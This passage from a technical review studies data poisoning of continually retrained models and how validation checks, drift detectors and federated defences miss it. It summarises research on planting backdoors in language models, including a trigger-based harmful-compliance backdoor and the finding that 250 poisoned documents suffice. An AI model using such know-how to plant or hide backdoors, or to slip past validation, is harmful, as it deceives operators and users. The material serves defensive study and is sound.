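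RONI failed against attacks that aimed to block a specific future message. Its validation messages came from existing mail, so they did not show the attack's effect on a message that had yet to arrive.

Ten years later, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found the same weakness in other systems. They ran RONI against targeted attacks on an Android malware detector and on a model that predicts which software vulnerabilities have working exploits. When RONI finished in time, it prevented none of the attacks. It often timed out on the malware data, and always on a third system, which predicted data breaches. They did not run it on their image classifier, because that would have meant training more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold they wanted to test.

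The poisoned examples in these attacks did little damage individually but worked in combination. The one-parameter example shows why this is a problem for RONI. If 100 values in a batch of 1,000 are poisoned, together they move θ by 0.05 in the first round and raise the squared-error loss by 0.0025. One poisoned value alone moves θ by only 0.0005 and raises the loss by 0.00000025. Because the loss grows with the square of the shift, the 100 separate increases add up to only a hundredth of the joint increase.

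Lowering RONI's threshold catches more poison, but Suciu and colleagues found that it also rejects more harmless examples, and the attacker can respond by making each poisoned example weaker. They also tested a version that measures the effect of each example on the attacker's intended target. This version reversed 15 per cent of the attacks on the malware detector, 20 per cent on the breach predictor and 40 per cent on the exploit predictor. However, the exploit predictor's performance fell to 67 per cent of the clean model's. This version also requires the defender to know what the attacker is targeting, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out.

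RONI has also had mixed results against general degradation, the use listed for it in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research. Jagielski and colleagues ran regression experiments with poison that resembled the ordinary training data, and their own method, TRIM, achieved an error 71 times lower than RONI's. On the house-price data, RONI took an average of 15.69 seconds and TRIM 0.02. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also criticises RONI for needing many samples and for not specifying how to choose the subsets, although that choice affects how much poison the method finds.

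### Comparing successive federated models

In federated learning, many participants, or clients, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data. A server then averages their changes into a new version. To protect privacy, the system may hide each client's changes from the server, so the server can't check them individually for poison. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, check the combined model instead, using the clients' private data as validation sets.

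In each round, a group of clients receives the new model and a history of recently accepted ones. For every class, each client calculates two changes between successive models:

- the change in the share of its examples that belong to the class and that the model gets wrong
- the change in the share of its examples that the model wrongly assigns to the class

If a model starts to mistake cars for birds, both the errors on cars and the wrong assignments to "bird" go up. With ten classes, the client has 20 numbers for each update and treats them as a point in a 20-dimensional space. It calculates how isolated the newest point is compared with the points for earlier updates. If the new point is more isolated than recent ones were on average, the client votes to reject the model. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the round and goes back to the previous model.

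Andreina and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor that made an image classifier label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the clients who checked the model had such pictures, so they could notice the backdoor only through its side effects on other images. The classifier had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds. With a history of 20 updates and five votes out of ten needed for rejection, the clients caught every poisoned update and wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean ones. But each set-up included only 15 poisoned updates, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 18 per cent.

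Voting greatly reduced the number of false alarms. When the server ran the same check alone on its own data, it wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent of clean updates. If each of ten clients had a false alarm rate of 15 per cent and made mistakes independently, five or more would wrongly reject the same clean update only about 1 per cent of the time. The actual rate was higher, possibly because the clients were all checking the same model and tended to make the same mistakes.

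The voting also made it harder for attackers to adapt. An attacker who knew the method could adjust a poisoned model until it passed the check on the attacker's own data, but could not see the other clients' data. The server and clients voting together caught all of these adapted updates, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three data splits.

The settings need careful tuning. With a history of 10 updates instead of 20, the method missed every attack on a second data set, of handwritten characters. With 30, the clients missed up to 60 per cent of the attacks on the first data set. The vote is reliable only if no more than about three in ten clients are malicious. The method also requires sending about 200 megabytes of history to each selected client in each round, although the researchers estimate that compression could reduce this to 20.

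BaFFLe did much worse in a later test reported in *CrowdGuard* (2022), which proposes a rival defence. The attacker constrained the poisoned model to make it less conspicuous, and the backdoor still worked on 80 per cent of the relevant inputs with BaFFLe in place. The test did not repeat the original experiment exactly, because it used a less fully trained model, after a warm-up of 30 clean rounds. *CrowdGuard*'s standard set-up also gives the attacker 45 per cent of the clients, more than BaFFLe's vote can tolerate. If this test used the same share, that could explain part of the failure.

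*CrowdGuard* also makes the more basic criticism that BaFFLe works only if a backdoor changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs, which a careful attacker will try to avoid. The paper's own defence uses the outputs of all the network's layers, not just the final predictions. It removes individual poisoned contributions, whereas BaFFLe discards every contribution in a rejected round, including the honest ones.

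Slow poisoning is a further concern in online retraining. Andreina and colleagues tested attacks in which a single update planted the whole backdoor, which makes a sudden change in the error rates more likely. An attacker who spreads the same change over many rounds can keep each step within the normal variation. Each poisoned model that the clients accept then joins the history they use to judge the next one.

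## When validation predictions mislead

Validation predictions alone cannot establish whether poisoning has worked. Biased predictions indicate successful poisoning only if clean retraining would not have produced the same bias and the attacker wanted it. Normal predictions rule out successful poisoning only if the validation data are clean, the operator has not overused them, and the damage would be visible in predictions on those data.

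### Bias without an attacker

A change in who uses a service can bias a model that nobody has attacked. *Federated Continual Learning* (2025) gives the example of an online shop where visitors from search engines fall from 50 to 30 per cent of traffic, while visitors from social media rise from 30 to 50 per cent. If 4 per cent of search visitors, 1 per cent of social media visitors and 3 per cent of everyone else buy something, the overall purchase rate falls from 2.9 to 2.3 per cent. A model that doesn't use the source of each visit, and correctly predicted 2.9 per cent before the change, would now predict too many purchases, even though no group of visitors behaves differently. A model that used the source and had the correct purchase rate for each one would stay unbiased.

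A change in class proportions has a similar effect. Suppose a spam filter catches 90 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 2 per cent of legitimate mail. When 20 per cent of the mail is spam, the filter flags 19.6 per cent of messages. When spam doubles to 40 per cent, the same filter flags 37.2 per cent, so the shortfall grows from 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. An operator might suspect that someone was training the filter to let spam through. The operator could check this by measuring the error rates within each class, which stay at 10 per cent for spam and 2 per cent for legitimate mail unless the new spam is also harder to recognise.

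Wrong labels can bias the measured error. If a faulty instrument adds 0.1 to every validation label in the one-parameter example, a perfect model has a mean signed error of −0.1. Averaging tends to cancel out random mistakes but not consistent ones like this. The operator can ask a second person to relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. This exposes careless labelling, but not mistakes that both people make because their instructions are wrong.

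Faults in the training data are harder to distinguish from an attack. Pawlak and colleagues poisoned the data with standard image corruptions, and their attacker needed no access to the model or to any other task. A damaged camera that produced the same corruptions might do the same harm.

Real drift is the hardest case. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in the right answers for kinds of input that the model has already received. Suppose nobody attacks the model in the one-parameter example, but the mean of the true values moves from 0 to 0.5. The batch mean is 0.5, as it was under attack, so θ again rises to 0.439 by round 20. If the validation labels predate the drift, the signed error is also 0.439.

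New labels would distinguish drift from poisoning. After the drift, the model starts 0.5 too low and is only 0.061 too low by round 20, whereas under attack it starts correct and gets worse. But the new labels must come from a source the attacker can't influence. The attacked model would also seem to start 0.5 too low and then improve if it were measured against labels from the poisoned stream.

### Why drift detectors don't identify the cause

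A drift detector is a program that monitors a data stream, usually through the classifier's errors, and signals when the classifier needs to change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two levels of signal. After a warning, the system starts storing recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. After a drift signal, the new classifier replaces the old one.

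Suppose a detector compares the latest 1,000 predictions with 1,000 earlier ones, of which 10 per cent were wrong. It calculates how likely a difference in error rate at least as large as the observed one would be to arise by chance. It gives a warning if that probability is below 5 per cent and a drift signal if it is below 0.3 per cent. If 14 per cent of the latest predictions are wrong, the probability is about 0.6 per cent and the detector gives a warning. At 15 per cent wrong, it signals drift. Other detectors adjust the number of predictions they compare, or track the gap between one error and the next, which makes them better at detecting slow changes but worse at detecting sudden ones.

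These calculations do not identify the cause of a change. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that existing detectors measure how much the new data differ from the old without analysing the content of the new data. A false alarm can do harm because the replacement classifier has learned from the most recent data, including the poison. Poison that contradicts a real change can also slow the system's adaptation to that change.

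Korycki and Krawczyk tested five existing detectors on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples. Half were artificial and half came from real sources such as network traffic. In one experiment, they randomly mislabelled between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples. At 5 or 10 per cent, the classifiers that relied on these detectors became less accurate but still performed acceptably. Above 10 per cent, the detectors failed to trigger replacement at the right times, and in many cases accuracy approached that of random guessing.

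The paper's own detector trains a neural network to reconstruct the data and treats a change in the trend of the reconstruction error as a sign of drift. Two additional mechanisms reduce the influence of suspicious examples. With this detector, accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream, even with 25 per cent of the labels wrong. But randomly wrong labels only crudely imitate an attack, and accuracy is only indirect evidence that a detector can tell poison from drift. The paper's summary score is also hard to interpret. Its formula gives the share of performance that a method loses under attack, so lower scores should be better, yet the tables rank the highest scores first.

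Their design assumes that real drift becomes increasingly common in the stream, while attacks are occasional and affect only a small part of it. That assumption might not hold for a patient attacker. Error-based detectors can also miss poison. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, note that an attacker can design poisoned examples to keep their original classification, so the error rate doesn't change.

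In some systems, the drift detector also selects the data for the next round of retraining. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a malware classifier whose operator expands the training set with the files that a drift detector ranks as most unusual. Analysts inspect the highest-ranked files (500 in most of the experiments) and block any malware they find. To succeed, an attacker has to get a malicious file past the classifier and keep it out of the group that analysts inspect.

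Yang and colleagues found that some changes that fooled the classifier worked poorly against the drift detector. An operator who measured only the classifier's bias would overestimate how well such an attack worked. The remedy is to measure whether the attack achieved its goal against the whole system, including the analysts.

### Comparing with a model trained on trusted data

To check whether poison caused a bias, the operator can train a second model only on data from trusted sources over the same period, then compare the two models on trusted labels. If both show the bias, the cause is probably something that also affects trusted data, such as drift. If only the main model shows it, the operator can retrain several times, leaving out one of the other sources each time.

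In the one-parameter example, retraining without the poisoned tenth of the data brings the prediction back to 0. If drift had moved all the data, leaving out any one source would make no difference. But drift can also affect only one source. If the suspect data come from a new group of customers who really behave differently, removing them will change the model just as removing poison would, so someone has to investigate the source itself.

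An attacker who uses many accounts is harder to find this way. If the poison comes from ten sources that each supply 1 per cent of the data, removing one of them lowers the value at which the model settles only from 0.5 to about 0.455. The trusted model can also be too imprecise to help. If it is fitted to only 100 trusted values, its error will typically be about 0.1, so it can't confirm a bias of that size.

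The operator must also know which data came from which source. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) list poisoned data and data drift as separate risks, and recommend a cryptographically signed log of where data came from and how it changed. The log helps trace maliciously modified data to its source, but it can't show that an authentic source is honest.

The choice of comparison model can reverse the conclusion about whether poisoning worked. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 examples. In one version, 100 of the examples were poison that taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They then tested the original model, the poisoned version and a version fine-tuned without poison on 100 questions from each of three standard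 tests.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model seems badly damaged compared with the original, but it did better than the one given the same amount of fine-tuning without poison. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the fall in performance to the fine-tuning examples. None were multiple-choice, so the models had trouble answering with a letter. The poisoned model complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but neither comparison shows that the attack had succeeded.

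### Poison in the validation set

The comparison also fails if the validation data contain poison. If the operator sets aside a random tenth of each incoming batch for validation, that tenth will have the same share of poison as the rest. In the one-parameter example, the mean validation label is then 0.5. The poisoned model, which settles at 0.5, has a signed error of zero, while the clean reference model has a signed error of −0.5. The poisoned model also has the lower validation loss, at 1.575 compared with 1.7, so an operator who chose between the two models by either measure would deploy the poisoned one.

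Slight contamination does little harm to a simple average. If 1 per cent of the validation values are poison, the poisoned model's signed error is 0.45 instead of 0.5. Some defences are much more sensitive to it. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) examines methods that rely on a base set, which is a set of examples the operator believes are clean. A single poisoned example in the base set made one method perform worse than random guessing. Contamination of 1 per cent reduced another method's score on a standard measure of detection performance by almost 40 per cent.

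The usual solution is to protect a small set of data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) assumes that the defender has 250 guaranteed-clean examples, because trusted people could produce or filter them by hand. With so few examples, a measured accuracy of 90 per cent has a margin of error of almost four percentage points either way. Human checkers can also miss poisoned files. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker whose poisoned files all have correct labels, and assume that the operator receives too many files to notice subtle changes in each one.

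*SAGE* (2026) proposes a small verified set that includes known poison, labelled as such, so the set doesn't have to be perfectly clean. Investigations of past incidents produce both clean and poisoned examples, so this approach could use evidence that defenders already have. However, it requires someone to have found poison before, and it may not help against a new kind of attack.

A protected set also goes out of date, and refreshing it from the stream can let in poisoned data. A reasonable compromise is to have trusted staff label a random sample of recent inputs. This keeps out the attacker's labels, though the attacker's inputs may still enter the sample.

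### Using the same validation set too often

Even a clean validation set becomes less reliable the more decisions are based on it. Suppose an operator trains 20 candidate models, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and tests them all on the same 1,000 examples. If the chance errors in the 20 measurements are independent, the best candidate will appear about 1.8 points more accurate than it is, which is enough to hide a fall in true accuracy to about 88 per cent.

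Repeated retraining creates the same problem more gradually. An operator who retrains every day and deploys only the updates that pass validation makes hundreds of decisions a year with the same validation set. An update is more likely to pass if its damage is on inputs that the set doesn't contain. Over time, the deployed model can get worse without a matching fall in its validation score.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a "reusable holdout" to prevent overfitting to held-out data. Analysts can use the training data freely but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm. The paper proves that this method works even when analysts base each new question on previous answers.

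The reusable holdout can handle only a limited number of "bad" hypotheses. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that number grows with the square of the size of the held-out set, so doubling the set lets it handle about four times as many. The method also protects only against overuse of the held-out data. If those data contain poison, its estimates will still be dependable, but they will measure how well the model performs on poisoned data.

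A simpler remedy is to replace the validation set regularly, but labelling is expensive. Detecting a shift of 0.1 in the one-parameter example took 620 points, so replacing the set weekly would require about 32,000 trusted labels a year.

### Damage that an average hides

Separate results for each subgroup can reveal harm that doesn't show in an overall score, as the per-class checks did for sixes and nines, but only if the operator checks the right group. The group may also be too small to measure accurately. If it makes up 2 per cent of users, a validation set of 1,000 would include only about 20 examples from that group. Even if the model got all 20 right, the group's true error rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

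Averages over time can hide damage too. Hu and Duan note that an attacker with a limited budget can either shift the mean of the changes to the data or increase their variance. In the one-parameter example, suppose the poisoned values are equally likely to be 5 or −5, and each batch contains only ten values. The prediction then does not tend to drift up or down, but its typical distance from zero rises from 0.07 to 0.13. An operator who averaged the signed error over many rounds would miss this, but could notice it by tracking how much the error varied.

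Backdoors are even harder to detect, because attackers design them not to affect predictions on ordinary inputs. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports results for eight attacks on an image classifier. Accuracy on clean images was between 86.2 and 87.1 per cent in every case, but accuracy on poisoned images ranged from 75.6 per cent for the weakest attack to 10.7 per cent for the strongest. An operator whose validation set lacked the trigger would therefore have had almost no idea which of these models was the most dangerous.

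### The 250-document study

A backdoor may also need very little poison. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained every configuration three times. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

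The researchers had each model continue 300 passages that the models had not trained on, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. Because each model was compared with its own output without the trigger, a model that simply wrote badly would not have counted as a success.

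The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack therefore worked on the largest model even though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

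This result is very different from the one-parameter example, where the effect of poison is proportional to its share of the batch. This is probably because every honest value in that example pulls the prediction back towards zero, whereas ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to correct what the model does after it. A tiny poisoning fraction p therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack of this kind.

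The most detailed evidence about behaviour on ordinary text comes from a related experiment with Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, in which the trigger made the poisoned model switch from English to German. Without the trigger, the model kept to English as reliably as before. Its scores on eight standard tests were within one percentage point of the clean model's, with four higher, three lower and one the same.

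The poison had one side effect: phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch too. This became rare again after further training on clean text. An operator could test for it only by knowing roughly what the trigger looked like.

The figure of 250 does not apply to every training setup. The researchers tested simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch instead of updating a deployed service. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 per cent success rate fell from 90 to 20 as they raised the learning rate.

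Backdoors can also fade. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and in a fine-tuning experiment with Llama, enough clean data almost removed it. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training, and in their simplified test it mostly disappeared. A service that keeps retraining might therefore lose a backdoor after an attacker stops poisoning the data, but these experiments don't show how long that would take.

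Subgroup results and fresh samples don't help if none of the inputs contain the trigger. Yudin and colleagues propose a check on incoming inputs that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender repeatedly adds random noise of different strengths to an input and measures how much the model's output changes. The researchers expect the output to change most for inputs with a trigger, because the noise can disrupt the trigger and reverse the model's decision. It should change less for unfamiliar but clean inputs, and least for familiar ones.

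Preliminary results on network traffic and Android malware were encouraging, but too little noise leaves the trigger intact, and too much also changes the output for inputs without the trigger. The check works on one input at a time, so it can help block an attack as it happens but does not show that a model has no backdoor.

### A good score before a bad update

A validation score describes the current model, but the next model also depends on the next batch of data. In the one-parameter example, a model at θ = 0 has a perfect score, but one entirely poisoned batch would move its prediction to 0.5. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports an image-classification experiment in which accuracy stayed near 82 per cent and then fell to 27.66 per cent after a single update.

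NSA, CISA and partner agencies call for validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. This would catch a sudden collapse before it reached users, as long as the service doesn't release updates faster than the operator can test them. But the most recent saved model may already contain the changes that made the collapse possible, so the operator may have to restore a version from before the poisoning began.

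## What a loss that stops changing shows

The second check looks for a plateau, a stretch of rounds in which a loss hardly changes. A plateau suggests that the model has stopped changing, at least in ways that affect that loss. It does not show what the model has become or whether that is what the attacker wanted.

### Four losses that can level off

A claim that "the loss" has converged could refer to any of four losses. The table gives each one for the one-parameter example, in which an attacker wants to shift the prediction from 0 to 1.

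| Loss | Formula | Start of attack | Round 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming batch | ½[(θ − 0.5)² + 3.15] | 1.700 | 1.577 | 1.575 |
| Clean validation data | ½(θ² + 1) | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.625 |
| Attacker's objective | ½(θ − 1)² | 0.500 | 0.157 | 0.125 |
| Poisoned values alone | ½(θ − 5)² | 12.500 | 10.400 | 10.125 |

The 3.15 in the first row is the variance of the mixed batch, which no choice of θ can remove. All four losses level off, but the validation loss rises while the other three fall.

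A plateau in the loss on the incoming batch shows that the model fits the current mixture of honest and poisoned data about as well as it can. This loss is the easiest to watch, because the operator already calculates it during training, but it is also the most misleading. Its fall looks like successful learning, and it flattens early. By round 20 it has covered 98.5 per cent of the distance to its limit, compared with 88 per cent for the prediction and 77 per cent for the validation loss. It flattens early because further changes to the model hardly affect the incoming loss near its minimum.

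The incoming loss does give one clear warning. It jumps from 0.5 to 1.7 when the first poisoned batch arrives, because values of 5 are far from the current prediction. But an operator who starts watching after the jump will see only a smooth decline, and an attacker who uses less extreme values will cause a smaller jump.

A plateau in the clean validation loss shows that the damage visible in the validation data has stopped growing. To measure that damage, the operator has to compare the loss with the reference model's, which is 0.5 here. If the validation loss never moved, the attack may have had no effect, or it may be a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the validation set.

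When the attacker's loss levels off, the attack has stopped making progress. Here the loss stops at 0.125, so the prediction is still 0.5 short of the goal. The operator usually can't calculate this loss, because doing so requires knowing what the attacker wants.

The loss on the poisoned samples alone shows how closely the model fits them, but only someone who knows which samples are poisoned can calculate it. In the example, this loss stays high because the honest data prevent the model from predicting 5. A large neural network might memorise the poisoned samples and bring the loss close to zero, but that would not prove that it behaves as the attacker wants on new inputs. The loss could also be low from the start if the attacker chose samples whose labels the model already predicted.

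### Where the prediction settles

The update rule for the one-parameter example was

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(pa − θ(t))

Subtracting both sides from pa gives

pa − θ(t+1) = (1 − η)(pa − θ(t))

so each round multiplies the remaining distance to pa by 1 − η. The distance starts at pa, because θ starts at 0, and after t rounds it is pa(1 − η)^t. The prediction is therefore

θ(t) = pa(1 − (1 − η)^t)

With p = 0.1, a = 5 and η = 0.1, this tends to 0.5. The limit is the steady state, where a continually retrained model settles when the mix of clean and poisoned data stays the same. The learning rate η affects how quickly the model gets there but not where it ends up.

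An attacker who wants a shift of 1 therefore fails, like the one who wanted 0.6, even though every loss in the table converges. To get a shift above 1, the attacker would need more than 20 per cent of the data at a value of 5, or values above 10 with the same 10 per cent.

At the steady state, the poisoned data still affects the model in every round. The clean nine-tenths of the batch pull the prediction down by 0.045 and the poisoned tenth pulls it up by the same amount, so the loss stays flat.

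### What happens when the poison stops

If the attacker stops at the plateau, each clean round multiplies the prediction by 0.9, so the shift halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 rounds. It falls from 0.5 to about 0.24 after seven rounds and to below 0.05 after 22. The excess loss depends on the square of the shift, so it halves about every 3.3 rounds.

An attacker who stops poisoning at the plateau would soon lose the effect. They could stop safely only if they needed the shift briefly or the operator had stopped retraining. The half-life of the shift depends on the learning rate. With η = 0.01 it would be about 69 rounds, but the attacker would need correspondingly longer to build up the shift.

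After the poison has faded, the losses level off again, this time at their clean values. A flat stretch late in the record therefore can't show whether an attack took place earlier.

### A plateau as evidence of an attack

Honest data produce plateaus too. In the earlier example of drift, the prediction followed the same path as under attack, and the loss on the incoming batch is ½[(θ − 0.5)² + 1]. That loss is 1.075 lower than in the attacked stream in every round, so the round-to-round change is identical, and a rule based only on |L(t+1) − L(t)| can't distinguish the two streams.

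A rough calculation shows how little a plateau says about whether there has been an attack. Suppose that one stream in ten is under attack, and that the loss levels off within 100 rounds in 95 per cent of attacked streams and 90 per cent of clean ones. Seeing a plateau then raises the probability of an attack from 10 to only 10.5 per cent. By comparison, a bias test that detects 80 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean streams would raise it to 64 per cent. (In practice, drift would cause additional false alarms.)

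An attack can also succeed without producing a plateau, so someone who waits for the loss to settle before judging the attack can miss its success. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) studied a linear regression model that predicts the progression of diabetes. Their attacker could change the labels of 50 of the 320 training examples by up to 0.5, and aimed to keep the training loss as high as possible throughout. The best attack made the loss oscillate, and the model never converged stably.

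A plateau in the loss is more informative when an attack is known to be under way and the mix of data is constant, because it then suggests that the model is near its steady state. Whether that state is harmful depends on how far poisoned data can move the model, which several research groups have calculated for simple learners.

### How far changed labels can move a model

Margiotta and colleagues studied an attacker who changes the labels in a data stream. A "teacher" model supplies the correct labels, and a "student" model learns from them. The attacker wants the student to imitate a third model, the target, and can move each label from the teacher's answer toward the target's by s times the distance between them. At s = 0 the label is unchanged, at s = 1 it equals the target's answer, and above 1 it overshoots.

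The attacker pays for the student's distance from the target and for the size of the changes, with a parameter C that sets the cost of changes. If the models are linear and the batches very large, the student fits the altered labels and settles the same fraction s of the way to the target. In the long run, the attacker therefore minimises

(1 − s)² + Cs²

which gives s = 1/(1 + C). At C = 1 the student settles halfway between teacher and target, and at C = 4 only a fifth of the way. The attacker has done the best they can by their own measure, but the student still falls short of the target unless changes are free.

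A small difference in the level where the validation loss settles can separate a failed attack from a completely successful one. Suppose the sign of the prediction determines which of two classes an input belongs to, and the target always gives the opposite of the teacher's answer. The student's prediction is then 1 − 2s times the teacher's. At s = 0.49, the prediction is 2 per cent of its normal size but still has the right sign, so accuracy is 100 per cent. At s = 0.51, every sign is wrong and accuracy is zero, but the squared error on clean data is only about 8 per cent higher.

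This jump occurs at C = 1 and is perfectly sharp only in the limit of very large batches. With smaller batches, the student keeps fluctuating around its average position, and accuracy falls more smoothly as the attack gets stronger.

Smaller batches also help the attacker. With C = 1, the average student settles 75 per cent of the way to the target if examples arrive one at a time, 55 per cent in batches of ten, and 50 per cent in very large batches. Batch size matters because this attacker uses the same s for the whole batch. With a single example, they can make a large change when the input strongly affects the student and a small one otherwise. If the attacker chooses a separate s for every example, the average student settles 75 per cent of the way at any batch size.

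These finite-batch results are for a greedy attacker that gives the next round's result extra weight to allow for how long each change will last. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker failed badly, but in simulations of the linear model this one did almost as well as an attacker who knew the whole future stream.

If the attacker controls only a fraction p of a large batch, the student settles at 1/(1 + C/p) of the way to the target. With p = 0.1 and C = 0.1, the student settles halfway. Each poisoned label then moves five times the full distance to the target, so the outcome is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, as in the one-parameter example. The formula assumes the attacker does not adjust for the clean samples in the batch.

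Margiotta and colleagues tested the theory on real images. They attacked logistic regression and a small neural network that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, and two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, that distinguished cats from dogs. In the larger networks, only the last layer kept learning during the attack. Accuracy collapsed in all four models once the attack was strong enough.

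VGG11 and ResNet18 also settled some distance from the teacher when the attack was effectively absent. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero during training. An operator who compared these models with the correct answers, rather than with a reference model trained in the same way, might have mistaken the gap for the effect of poison.

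The theory leaves out drift and any defence by the operator. It also concerns the long run, and Margiotta and colleagues warn that attacks slow the learning of complex models. In such models, a loss that hardly changes may mean that the attack is still progressing slowly.

### Dragging a running mean

Kloft and Laskov's attacker places each poisoned point one radius ahead of the detector's current mean, unlike the attacker in the one-parameter example. If all the new data come from this attacker and each point has a constant weight of 1/n, the mean moves i/n radii after i points and never settles. If the weight shrinks as data accumulate, the mean moves at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is now the number of points at the start.

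The loss on the incoming data does not reflect this movement. Each poisoned point is exactly one radius from the current mean, so a loss based on that distance stays constant from the first poisoned point on, while the model keeps moving away. In this case a plateau does not even show that the model has stopped changing.

Honest data put a limit on the movement. Suppose that the attacker supplies a share p of the stream and the mean has moved D radii. On average, the poison pulls it forward with strength p, and the honest points pull it back with strength (1 − p)D. The two balance at

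D = p/(1 − p)

An attacker who controls 10 per cent of the data can move the mean by only 0.11 radii on average. Moving it by one radius takes half the data, and moving it by three radii takes three quarters. An attack that needs a larger shift than the attacker's share of the data allows will fail, however long it lasts.

This result assumes that the detector keeps learning from every honest point. But as the mean moves, some honest points end up more than one radius from it, and the detector rejects them. The attacker's share of the accepted data then grows, which makes it easier to move the mean further.

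Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a system that monitors false alarms, the share of honest points that the detector rejects. If this share exceeds a limit α, the system restores a safe version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. The average displacement can then be no more than

(p + α(1 − p)) / ((1 − p)(1 − α))

For p = 0.1, this is 0.12 radii if α is 1 per cent and 0.23 radii if α is 10 per cent. The operator therefore gets a guarantee by limiting the false alarm rate on honest traffic, not by waiting for the loss to settle. Enforcing that limit requires a reliable estimate of the rate, and so some trusted data.

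### When filters stop an attack

A filter that rejects suspicious examples can also limit how far poison moves a model. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) works out when such filters succeed for logistic regression that updates on one example at a time. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the filter and the whole clean stream, can insert poisoned examples anywhere in that stream, and wants the final model to be close to a chosen target.

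They distinguish an "easy" regime, in which a simple attack reaches the target quickly, from a "hard" one, in which no number of poisoned examples is enough to reach it. Between the two, the outcome depends on the details. In the easy regime, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so halving the distance to the target takes a fixed number of extra examples.

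A filter that rejects examples only for being too large is always in the easy regime. It limits how far each example can move the model but not in which direction, so the attacker uses more examples. A filter based on how far an example lies from the centre of its class can be in either regime, depending on how strict it is. The same is true of the "slab" filter, which measures that distance only along the line joining the centres of the two classes. Both need clean data at the start to find the centres, and the theory assumes the attacker can't change those data.

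In experiments on four data sets, the slab filter was the strongest of the three. It could block the attacks while still accepting 70 to 80 per cent of the clean examples. Stricter filters aren't necessarily better, because they also reject data that the model needs. With 10 per cent poison, the error over a whole stream was mostly lowest when the filter accepted 70 or 90 per cent of clean examples.

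Wang and colleagues also showed that how quickly clean data undo the poison depends on the task. In one of their examples, each input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Every clean example teaches the model the whole task, so an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of the clean examples.

In another case, the inputs have 10,000 dimensions. Each clean example contains information about only one dimension and so corrects only that one, while a poisoned example can affect many at once. With the same share of poison, the attacker has a more than 99 per cent chance of causing errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. The half-life of 6.6 rounds is therefore specific to the one-parameter case, in which every clean value corrects the same parameter.

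The experiments on real data fit this explanation. The attacks did the least harm on a breast cancer data set with nine features and the most on film reviews with 100 features, where weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples.

### Proving a limit on the damage

If an operator can prove in advance how much damage poisoning could do, they don't have to infer it from a curve. Such a proof is called a certificate. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) develops one for attackers who watch an online learner and adapt their poison as it changes. The attacker can use any strategy, provided that each new data point has a fixed probability of being poisoned and the poison comes from a limited set, such as values within a certain distance of the true mean.

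The certificate limits the average damage over the long run. It uses a function V that gives every possible model θ a number. For any suitable choice of V, the average damage is at most the largest value that

(expected V after the next update) + (damage at θ) − V(θ)

can take for any model θ and any permitted poison. This works because V cannot keep rising or falling on average once the system is in its steady state. The two V terms therefore cancel over time and leave the average damage, which cannot exceed the largest value of the whole expression.

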